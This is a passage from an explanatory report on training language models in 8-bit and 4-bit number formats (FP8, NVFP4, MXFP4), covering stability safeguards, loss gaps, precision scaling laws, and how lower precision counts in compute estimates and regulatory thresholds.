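The same step solved the accumulation problem, since the 14-bit additions now ran over only 128 products at a time. A sum of 4,096 products became 32 short sums, which were added together in FP32. The copying takes time, but one group of threads can do it while another uses the matrix unit. DeepSeek found that 128 was the shortest interval that clearly improved precision without much overhead.

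DeepSeek ran all three matrix multiplications of the linear layers in FP8. It kept the embeddings (which turn tokens into vectors), the output layer, normalisation, attention and the part that selects experts in bfloat16 or FP32. Master weights and accumulated gradients were in FP32, but bfloat16 was enough for Adam's two running averages. Some activations were stored in a 12-bit format, E5M6, because the backward pass of attention needs them at higher precision.

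In trials on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with bfloat16. The full model then trained on 14.8 trillion tokens without a rollback. It was not also trained in bfloat16, so the evidence on accuracy comes from the smaller trials.

### Was FP8 stable enough to pay off?

In *To FP8 and Back Again*, Lee, Bae and colleagues (2024) argued that the FP8 methods available before DeepSeek-V3 were too fragile to save money. A failed training run loses all progress since the last saved copy, and extra searches for workable settings take time. These losses can outweigh the gain from faster arithmetic. Checking whether an FP8 run is keeping up with bfloat16 also means paying for a bfloat16 run.

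Researchers tested MS-AMP, an open-source FP8 library, on two small language models. A 120-million-parameter model trained on carefully filtered web text did as well in FP8 as in bfloat16. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model trained on a different dataset did worse in FP8 than in bfloat16, and the gap remained after six times as many training steps. The researchers suspect that FP8 may work well only on clean data, though the two experiments also used different models.

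They also simulated formats with eight exponent bits and fewer mantissa bits in a 7-billion-parameter model. With three or four mantissa bits, training diverged within 5,000 steps. With five, the loss looked normal, but it was more sensitive to small changes in the model's outputs, and the measure of this sensitivity was about three times its bfloat16 value (0.628 against 0.215). The simulation was harsher than most FP8 methods because it cut off the extra mantissa bits instead of rounding to nearest, which makes every number smaller or leaves it unchanged, and because it shortened the results of matrix multiplications as well as their inputs. The results therefore suggest that instability grows gradually as mantissa bits are removed, but they are weaker evidence that three bits are too few.

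Lee and colleagues saw DeepSeek's custom software as confirming their view, since DeepSeek would not have needed it if earlier methods had been good enough. They seem to be right about the earlier methods, but DeepSeek-V3 also showed that finer scaling could make FP8 work at very large scale. Their warning about late failures still applies. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Fishman, Chmiel, Banner and Soudry in which a 7-billion-parameter model in FP8 began to diverge only after 200 billion tokens.

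### How NVFP4 scales its blocks

The range problem is far worse in four bits. E2M1's positive values run only from 0.5 to 6, so if the largest entry is scaled to 6, any entry less than 1/24 its size rounds to zero. A usable 4-bit format therefore needs a separate scale for each small group of values.

MXFP4, from the industry standard for short formats, has one scale per 32 values, and the scale must be a power of two. NVIDIA's NVFP4 has one per 16 and stores it in E4M3, so the scale can fit the block more closely. Since E4M3 covers a limited range, NVFP4 adds a second scale in FP32 for the whole array. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* gives the procedure:

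1. Compute the array's scale, S = 6 × 448 / (largest magnitude in the array).
2. For each block, divide the largest magnitude by 6, multiply by S and round to E4M3. This is the stored block scale.
3. Divide the stored scale by S to get the block's actual scale, divide the 16 values by that, and round them to E2M1.

If the largest entry in an array is 12, then S = 224. For a block whose largest entry is 0.96, the stored scale is 0.16 × 224 = 35.84, which rounds to 36, so the actual scale is 36/224, or about 0.161. The entry 0.96 becomes 6 and decodes to 0.964. An entry of 0.3 becomes 2 and decodes to 0.321, while an entry of 0.03 becomes zero. MXFP4 would round the scale of 0.16 up to 0.25, so 0.96 would decode to 1, 0.3 would decode to 0.25, and the value 6 would go unused.

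In NVIDIA's comparison on an 8-billion-parameter model and a trillion tokens, the loss gap was about 1.5% with NVFP4 and 2.5% with MXFP4.

### What keeps 4-bit training on course

The 12-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA trained on 10 trillion tokens needed four safeguards in addition to good scaling. When the researchers removed them one at a time, starting from a checkpoint at 3.43 trillion tokens, the loss got worse each time.

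Random Hadamard transforms spread outliers over their neighbours. A Hadamard matrix H of size 16 × 16, scaled so that HᵀH is the identity, has entries of +1/4 and −1/4. Multiplying 16 values by it turns each into a mixture of all of them, so a lone value of 16 contributes 4 or −4 to every entry. The results have more similar sizes, and fewer of them round to zero. Random sign changes guard against regular patterns. Without them, 16 equal values would combine into one large value and 15 zeros, creating an outlier where there was none. The transform cancels in the weight gradient, because

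(H X)ᵀ (H G_Z) = Xᵀ Hᵀ H G_Z = Xᵀ G_Z.

NVIDIA applies it only there. The other two multiplications would require transforming the weights as well, in different directions in the forward and backward passes, so the two passes would use slightly different rounded weights.

Ordinary block scaling has the same problem, since the backward pass uses the transposed weight matrix and would group the weights along columns instead of rows. It would then compute the gradient of a slightly different function from the one the forward pass computed. NVIDIA avoids this by giving each 16 × 16 block of weights a single scale, so the scaling is the same in both passes.

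Stochastic rounding prevents small gradients from always being rounded to zero. In E2M1, it rounds a scaled gradient of 0.1 up to 0.5 one time in five on average, while rounding to nearest always gives zero.

The last safeguard is to leave some layers in bfloat16. Training diverged when every linear layer was in 4 bits. The final layers caused the divergence, apparently because they need more range and precision. NVIDIA kept 16% of the linear layers in bfloat16, mostly at the end of the network, though training also remained stable in a test with fewer bfloat16 layers.

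The 12-billion-parameter 4-bit model's validation loss was less than 1% above that of an FP8 run for most of training and slightly more than 1.5% above it at the end. The two models scored about the same on most tests. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. On two programming tests the 4-bit model was about three points behind, a gap the researchers suspect is partly noise.

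### Nemotron 3 Ultra

In June 2026 NVIDIA used NVFP4 for a much larger model. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active for each token, pretrained on 20 trillion tokens. NVIDIA kept the final 15% of layers in higher precision, along with other parts of the network, including the attention projections and the embeddings.

Because a complete bfloat16 run for comparison would have been very expensive, NVIDIA took copies of the 4-bit model at 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and trained each for another 74 billion tokens in bfloat16. On average, the 4-bit run's loss was less than 0.4% above that of the copies. The gap to a model trained in bfloat16 from the start could be larger, because the copies had already been through trillions of tokens of 4-bit training, and the gap was still growing for the first two, from 0.27% to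 0.33% and from 0.28% to 0.34%.

Training diverged twice. A change meant to speed up communication caused the first divergence, at about 8 trillion tokens, by moving the accumulation of the output layer's gradients from FP32 to bfloat16. Two auxiliary predictors shared that layer, and their contributions to its gradient were so small that bfloat16 rounded them away. NVIDIA went back to an earlier checkpoint and restored FP32 accumulation, and training recovered.

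The second divergence came at about 16 trillion tokens, and its cause is still unknown. Switching everything to bfloat16 did not stop it. The loss gap in the third branch shrank to 0.03%, but only because both versions were diverging in the same way. Continued 4-bit rounding was therefore not driving the divergence at that point. Earlier 4-bit training could still have left the model in a bad state, since activations in the early layers had been growing abnormally since about 7.5 trillion tokens. NVIDIA returned to the checkpoint at 15 trillion tokens, began lowering the learning rate early and ended training at 20 trillion.

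### Longer comparisons and the layers that need more bits

*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, October 2026) provides more direct evidence on the loss gap because it included complete bfloat16 runs. The researchers trained two models on a trillion tokens each and combined the best parts of several published methods. For gradients, they replaced stochastic rounding with random rotations followed by a small correction to each block's scale. Like stochastic rounding, this gives the right result on average, but with less error. For weights and activations, they chose between two possible scales for each block.

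With the last 15% of layers in bfloat16, the final loss gap was below 0.81% for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and below 1.2% for an 8-billion-parameter model without experts. These gaps are 0.36 and 0.24 percentage points smaller than with NVIDIA's 2025 method. With all layers of the 8-billion-parameter model in 4 bits, training diverged after 300 billion tokens, even with the improved method. The paper concludes that 4 bits cannot represent what the sensitive layers need, however carefully values are rounded.

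Agrusa and colleagues also found that short tests are misleading, because the ranking of the methods did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker methods often looked better at first.

This matters for *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which AMD published in the same month and which tackled a further problem called weight oscillation. A master weight that corresponds to about 2.5 lies midway between the E2M1 values 2 and 3, so tiny updates can make the rounded weight jump back and forth by 1. Every 200 steps, the method looks for weights whose rounded value has moved more than four times as far as the master weight, and sets those master weights to the rounded value. In a 20-billion-parameter model, this halved the difference from bfloat16, giving a validation loss of 3.3350 compared with 3.3283 for bfloat16. But the 4-bit arithmetic was simulated,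 and the run covered only about 2 billion tokens.

A November 2026 run complicates the finding that some layers must stay in bfloat16. In *Dory1.0-4B*, Fishman, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model in NVFP4 for its first 4.5 trillion tokens, without exempting the first or last layers, and then in bfloat16 for the next 1.5 trillion. The model repeatedly rescales its internal vectors to a fixed length, which may limit outliers. It is also half the size of the model that diverged, so the need for bfloat16 layers may depend on both architecture and scale.

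### Four-bit weights without 4-bit arithmetic

A model can have 4-bit weights without having gone through 4-bit training in this sense. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek's 2026 model family, which used FP4 quantization-aware training only after pretraining. This training prepares the models to run with rounded weights, mainly to save memory and time when people use them.

In each step, the software rounds the FP32 master weights of the experts to MXFP4, converts them to FP8 and multiplies in FP8. The conversion to FP8 loses nothing because E4M3 has two more mantissa bits than E2M1 and enough range to absorb the different scales of the 4-bit blocks, provided that those scales are close enough together. DeepSeek checked that they were. The backward pass uses the same FP8 weights and applies the gradients directly to the master weights, as if the rounding had not happened.

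The matrix multiplications for the experts therefore run no faster than in ordinary FP8 training. The model multiplies in 4 bits only in the component that selects which earlier tokens to attend to. *VR-SparseQuant* (2026) reports that a later release, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, also combines 4-bit expert weights with 8-bit activations.

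## How lower precision counts in measures of AI compute

FLOP is a count of the arithmetic operations in a training run, and FLOP/s is the rate at which a chip performs them. Lower precision raises the rate but doesn't change the count.

### Operations and speed

The three matrix multiplications in each linear layer each take two operations per weight and token, so a training run needs about

C = 6 × N × D

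operations, where N is the number of parameters active for each token and D is the number of training tokens. For DeepSeek-V3, this gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The formula leaves out attention and some smaller operations, and nothing in it depends on the number format.

The running time does depend on precision. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models and hardware, lists a peak of 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 16 bits for the H800, the Hopper GPU that DeepSeek used. At that speed, 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 920,000 GPU-hours, and FP8 at twice the speed would take half as long. Training usually reaches only 20% to 70% of peak speed, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023). At 40%, the same computation would take 2.3 million GPU-hours in 16 bits and 1.15 million in FP8.

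### Effective compute and double counting

Effective compute is the number of operations multiplied by a factor for better algorithms. A factor of 3 means that older methods would have needed three times as many operations to get an equally good model. Written out,

effective compute = (chips × time × FLOP/s achieved per chip) × algorithmic factor.

Estimates of training compute normally count a faster number format as an increase in FLOP/s. For example, a company that runs 10,000 GPUs for 90 days at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each performs 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If FP8 makes training 1.5 times faster, the same chips perform 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time. An analyst who also counts FP8 as a 1.5-fold algorithmic improvement counts the same speedup twice and gets 7.0 × 10²⁵, which is 2.25 times the original figure instead of 1.5 times.

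The algorithmic factor measures how many operations a method saves. The methods that low-precision training depends on, such as DeepSeek's finer scale factors, save none, so they don't raise this factor. If rounding makes the model slightly worse, the run needs more operations to reach the same loss, and the factor falls slightly below 1.

The speed gain from lower precision can also be counted in the number of operations. In *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026) measure compute in bfloat16-equivalent FLOP, dividing the operations in each format by that format's speed-up over bfloat16. Because this already lowers the operation count, the hardware speed has to stay at the bfloat16 rate. Either method works, as long as the gain is counted only once.

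### Speed within a format and between formats

Epoch AI estimates that the peak speed of machine-learning chips in 16-bit arithmetic has grown by 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years. It also finds that switching from ordinary FP32 to a lower-precision format brings average speed-ups of about 6 times for TF32, a 19-bit NVIDIA format, 11 times for 16-bit formats on tensor cores (units built for matrix multiplication) and 13 times for 8-bit integers (INT8) on tensor cores. The 11-fold gain from 16-bit formats equals almost eight years of growth at 36%.

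Lower-precision arithmetic is faster only partly because it uses fewer bits. NVIDIA's V100, a Volta GPU from 2017, reaches 1.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in FP32, 3.1 × 10¹³ in FP16 on its ordinary units and 1.2 × 10¹⁴ in FP16 on tensor cores. Halving the bits roughly doubled the speed, and the tensor cores then roughly quadrupled it.

The averages are also based on trend lines for different sets of chips, which makes INT8 look barely faster than 16-bit formats, although it is twice as fast on a single H100, a Hopper GPU. Epoch AI says that the H100 is 59 times faster in INT8 than in FP32, but the speeds in its data (2 × 10¹⁵ and 6.7 × 10¹³) give a factor of 30. The higher figure probably includes sparsity, a feature that doubles the nominal speed if at least two of every four consecutive values are zero.

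Shorter formats are not always faster, either. On NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra, INT8 runs at about a sixteenth of the 16-bit speed.

### The dispute over Huang's law

A trend in chip performance rises faster if it switches to shorter formats as chips support them than if it stays with one format, because each switch adds a one-time jump to the yearly growth. "Huang's law", named after NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang, switches formats in this way. Its 2024 version runs from the P100 of 2016, at 19 trillion FLOP/s in FP16, to the B200 of 2024, at 20,000 trillion FLOP/s in FP4 with sparsity. That is about a 1,000-fold gain in eight years, or 138% a year.

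In the MIT study *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) call this an overestimate and object that it mixes formats and uses only five GPUs or chip generations. Their own trends cover 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025.

| Trend | What it measures | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 16-bit speed on ordinary units | 36% |
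| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 16-bit speed, on tensor cores once chips have them | 62% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | the same, with sparsity | 73% |
| Huang's law | speed in the shortest format available, with sparsity | 138% |

Going from 16 to 4 bits multiplies the B200's figure by 4, and sparsity doubles it again. Without them, the chip reaches 2,500 trillion FLOP/s, and growth since the P100 drops from 138% to 84% a year. Much of the remaining difference between 84% and 62% probably comes from the starting point, since the P100 belonged to the last generation before tensor cores.

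The MIT figures also reflect some format changes. NVIDIA's GPUs had no FP16 hardware before 2016, so the study uses their FP32 speeds in the FP16 trend. Its FP32 trend, 51% a year, treats TF32 as FP32. Epoch AI's 16-bit trend is lower partly because it tracks tensor cores separately, which leaves out the jump in speed they brought, and partly because it includes chips from many manufacturers.

There is still a good case for counting the switch to a lower-precision format when models train in it. A company that moves from bfloat16 to FP8 finishes its training run sooner, and a measure that holds the format fixed misses this. According to Epoch AI, the use of new number formats and tensor cores accounts for about half of the improvement in performance since they arrived, and developers now commonly train in lower precision. A history of the computing power available for training should therefore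 include the switch, starting when developers adopted the format and using the speed they achieved. Forecasts should treat this source of growth separately because it is close to running out, with only two more halvings between 4 bits and 1.

### How quickly developers adopt a format

Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) dates past switches in numeric format. The researchers started with 837 notable models released between 2008 and 2025 and had a language model search technical reports and code for the training format. They could identify the format for 272 models. They compared the results with 194 hand-labelled cases and found 8 errors.

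FP16 and bfloat16 were each used in half of models by about their third year and became the default within five years. If FP8 follows the same path, it will be standard by around 2028, and 4-bit training may come after it. This projection is based on only two earlier formats, and one of them, bfloat16, replaced another 16-bit format.

The missing models are a bigger problem, because many high-profile recent models are closed and their developers published little about how they trained them. Early adopters of a new format tend to be among the largest models of their year, so the data may well make adoption at the frontier look later than it was.

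Epoch AI last updated the study in May 2025, and newer evidence comes from individual developers. In September 2025, *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* called FP8 training "widely adopted", and NVIDIA has since pretrained Nemotron 3 Ultra largely in 4 bits. NVIDIA has an interest in promoting formats its chips support, but 2028 now looks late for FP8, at least among large developers.

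### What remains of the peak speed-up

Fishman and colleagues report that pretraining Dory1.0-4B was only about 20% faster end to end with NVFP4 than with bfloat16, although NVFP4's peak rate on Blackwell is four to six times as high. Each step therefore took about 83% as long as it did in bfloat16. If the 4-bit multiplications had run four times faster and nothing else had changed, they would have accounted for just 22% of the bfloat16 step time.

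Their real share was probably larger, with part of the gain lost to overhead such as the extra pass over each array to find its largest entry. Larger models may gain more, since matrix multiplication usually takes up more of their time.

A shorter format can also reduce how much a model learns from each token. In NVIDIA's tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, MXFP4 needed 1.36 trillion tokens to reach the loss that NVFP4 reached with 1 trillion. Both formats have the same peak speed on Blackwell, so MXFP4 would take 36% longer to produce an equally good model. In general,

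net gain = end-to-end speed-up / token factor,

where the token factor is the number of tokens needed relative to the format used for comparison. If both formats ran four times faster than bfloat16, MXFP4's speed-up would be worth only 4 / 1.36 = 2.9 next to NVFP4's 4.

NVFP4 also has a token factor relative to bfloat16, which could be large. The extra 36% of tokens closed about one percentage point of the loss gap, from 2.5% to 1.5%. At the same rate, closing NVFP4's gap of 1.5% would take nearly 60% more tokens, which would more than cancel a 20% speed-up. This is a rough extrapolation from a single comparison, and newer methods have smaller gaps. NVIDIA also found that switching to bfloat16 near the end of training, when the learning rate falls, narrows the gap, and the pretraining of Dory1.0-4B followed the same pattern.

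### Scaling laws for precision

Scaling laws try to predict such penalties before a run begins. The usual starting point is a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + L₀.

L is the loss, and A, B, α and β are constants estimated from experiments. L₀ is the part of the loss that remains however large the model and the dataset become.

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, propose that training with P bits makes a model behave like one with fewer parameters. They replace N with an effective number of parameters,

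N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³,

where γ measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. The power of three combines the effects of rounding the weights, the activations and the values stored for attention. The researchers fitted the law to 465 training runs with models of up to 220 million parameters and checked its predictions on models of up to 1.7 billion.

They assume that the cost of an operation is proportional to its number of bits, so a run costs C = (6/16) × N × D × P. For a given budget, N × D is then proportional to 1/P. The best precision is the one that makes N_eff × D as large as possible, which means maximising

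(1 − e^(−P/γ))³ / P.

The budget does not appear in this expression, so the best precision is the same for small and large runs. Kumar and colleagues put it at 7 to 8 bits. Setting γ to 4, a round number for illustration, gives an optimum of 7.6 bits and the following values:

| Bits | N_eff / N | N_eff × D for the same budget (16 bits = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95% | 1.00 |
| 8 | 65% | 1.37 |
| 4 | 25% | 1.07 |
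| 3 | 15% | 0.83 |

At 4 bits, the model would need about four times as many parameters as its effective size, which cancels nearly all of the savings. Kumar and colleagues therefore doubted that going below 4 bits would be worthwhile. They also found that the best precision, otherwise fixed, rises with the logarithm of the compute budget if a developer has already decided on the model's size.

The 7-to-8-bit result depends on how the models were trained. Kumar and colleagues used integer formats, which have evenly spaced values, and rounded only in the forward pass. *QuEST* (2025) fitted a similar law to models trained with a better method and found that 4 bits did slightly better than 3 and clearly better than any higher precision.

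*Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* (2025), by researchers at Tencent and several universities, treats exponent and mantissa bits separately. Based on 366 runs, it adds a penalty to the standard formula:

(D^β / N^α) × log₂(g) / [c × (e + 0.5)^δ × (m + 0.5)^ν].

Here e and m are the numbers of exponent and mantissa bits, g is the number of values that share a scale factor, and c, δ and ν are fitted constants. Smaller groups reduce the penalty, and it disappears when every value has its own scale. Unlike in the earlier law, the penalty grows with the amount of data. Beyond a critical number of tokens, it grows faster than the benefit of more data, so further training makes the model worse. The researchers estimate that precisions between 4 and 8 bits give the best performance for the compute used, over a wide range of compute budgets.

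Kim and colleagues add a third kind of penalty, a constant that neither more data nor more parameters can remove. They illustrate it with a single weight θ, a loss of (θ − 1/4)² and rounding to whole numbers. The best rounded weight is 0, with a loss of 1/16. But the rounded weight repeats the cycle 1, 0, 0, 0 forever, an example of the weight oscillation that AMD's MXFP4 method addresses. The loss at 1 is 9/16, so the average loss is 3/16, which is 1/8 higher than if the weight stayed at 0.

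With this constant included, their law predicted the loss of larger models and longer runs more accurately than an earlier law without it. The constant also reverses the conclusion about budgets. The other parts of the loss shrink as a run grows, so the constant matters more and larger runs should use more bits. If NVFP4 is three times as fast as bfloat16 and 8-bit arithmetic is 1.8 times as fast, the forward pass should switch from 4 to 8 bits at about 10²⁰ FLOP and the backward pass at about 5 × 10²² FLOP. The backward pass can stay in 4 bits for larger runs because it contains two-thirds of the operations and is less sensitive to rounding. In a 430-million-parameter model, using NVFP4 only in the backward pass raised the loss by 0.32% to 0.72%, compared with 0.94% to 1.22% when it was used only in the forward pass.

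These thresholds are uncertain. The largest runs used to fit the law took about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the second threshold is about 250 times higher. Nemotron 3 Ultra took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the formula used for DeepSeek-V3. That is far into the range where the law predicts 8 bits is best, but NVIDIA chose 4 bits for most of the model's layers. Either the law extrapolates poorly or an 8-bit run with the same compute budget would have produced a better model.

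### Bits in compute rules

The EU AI Act counts operations regardless of their bit length, while US chip export controls weight them by it. If training a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, which brings additional duties. A 4-bit operation counts as much as a 32-bit one, so DeepSeek-V3 falls below the threshold in any format, but a developer who uses a faster format to fit more operations into the same time could cross it. Del Sozzo and colleagues summarise the US measure, a chip's total processing performance, as 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second) × (bits per operation), using the format that gives the highest result. One of the US thresholds is 4,800. An H100 scores about 15,800 in both 16 and 8 bits, because halving the bits doubles the speed. The score rises only if halving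 the bits more than doubles the speed, as on NVIDIA's B300, which scores 36,000 in 8 bits and 56,000 in 4.
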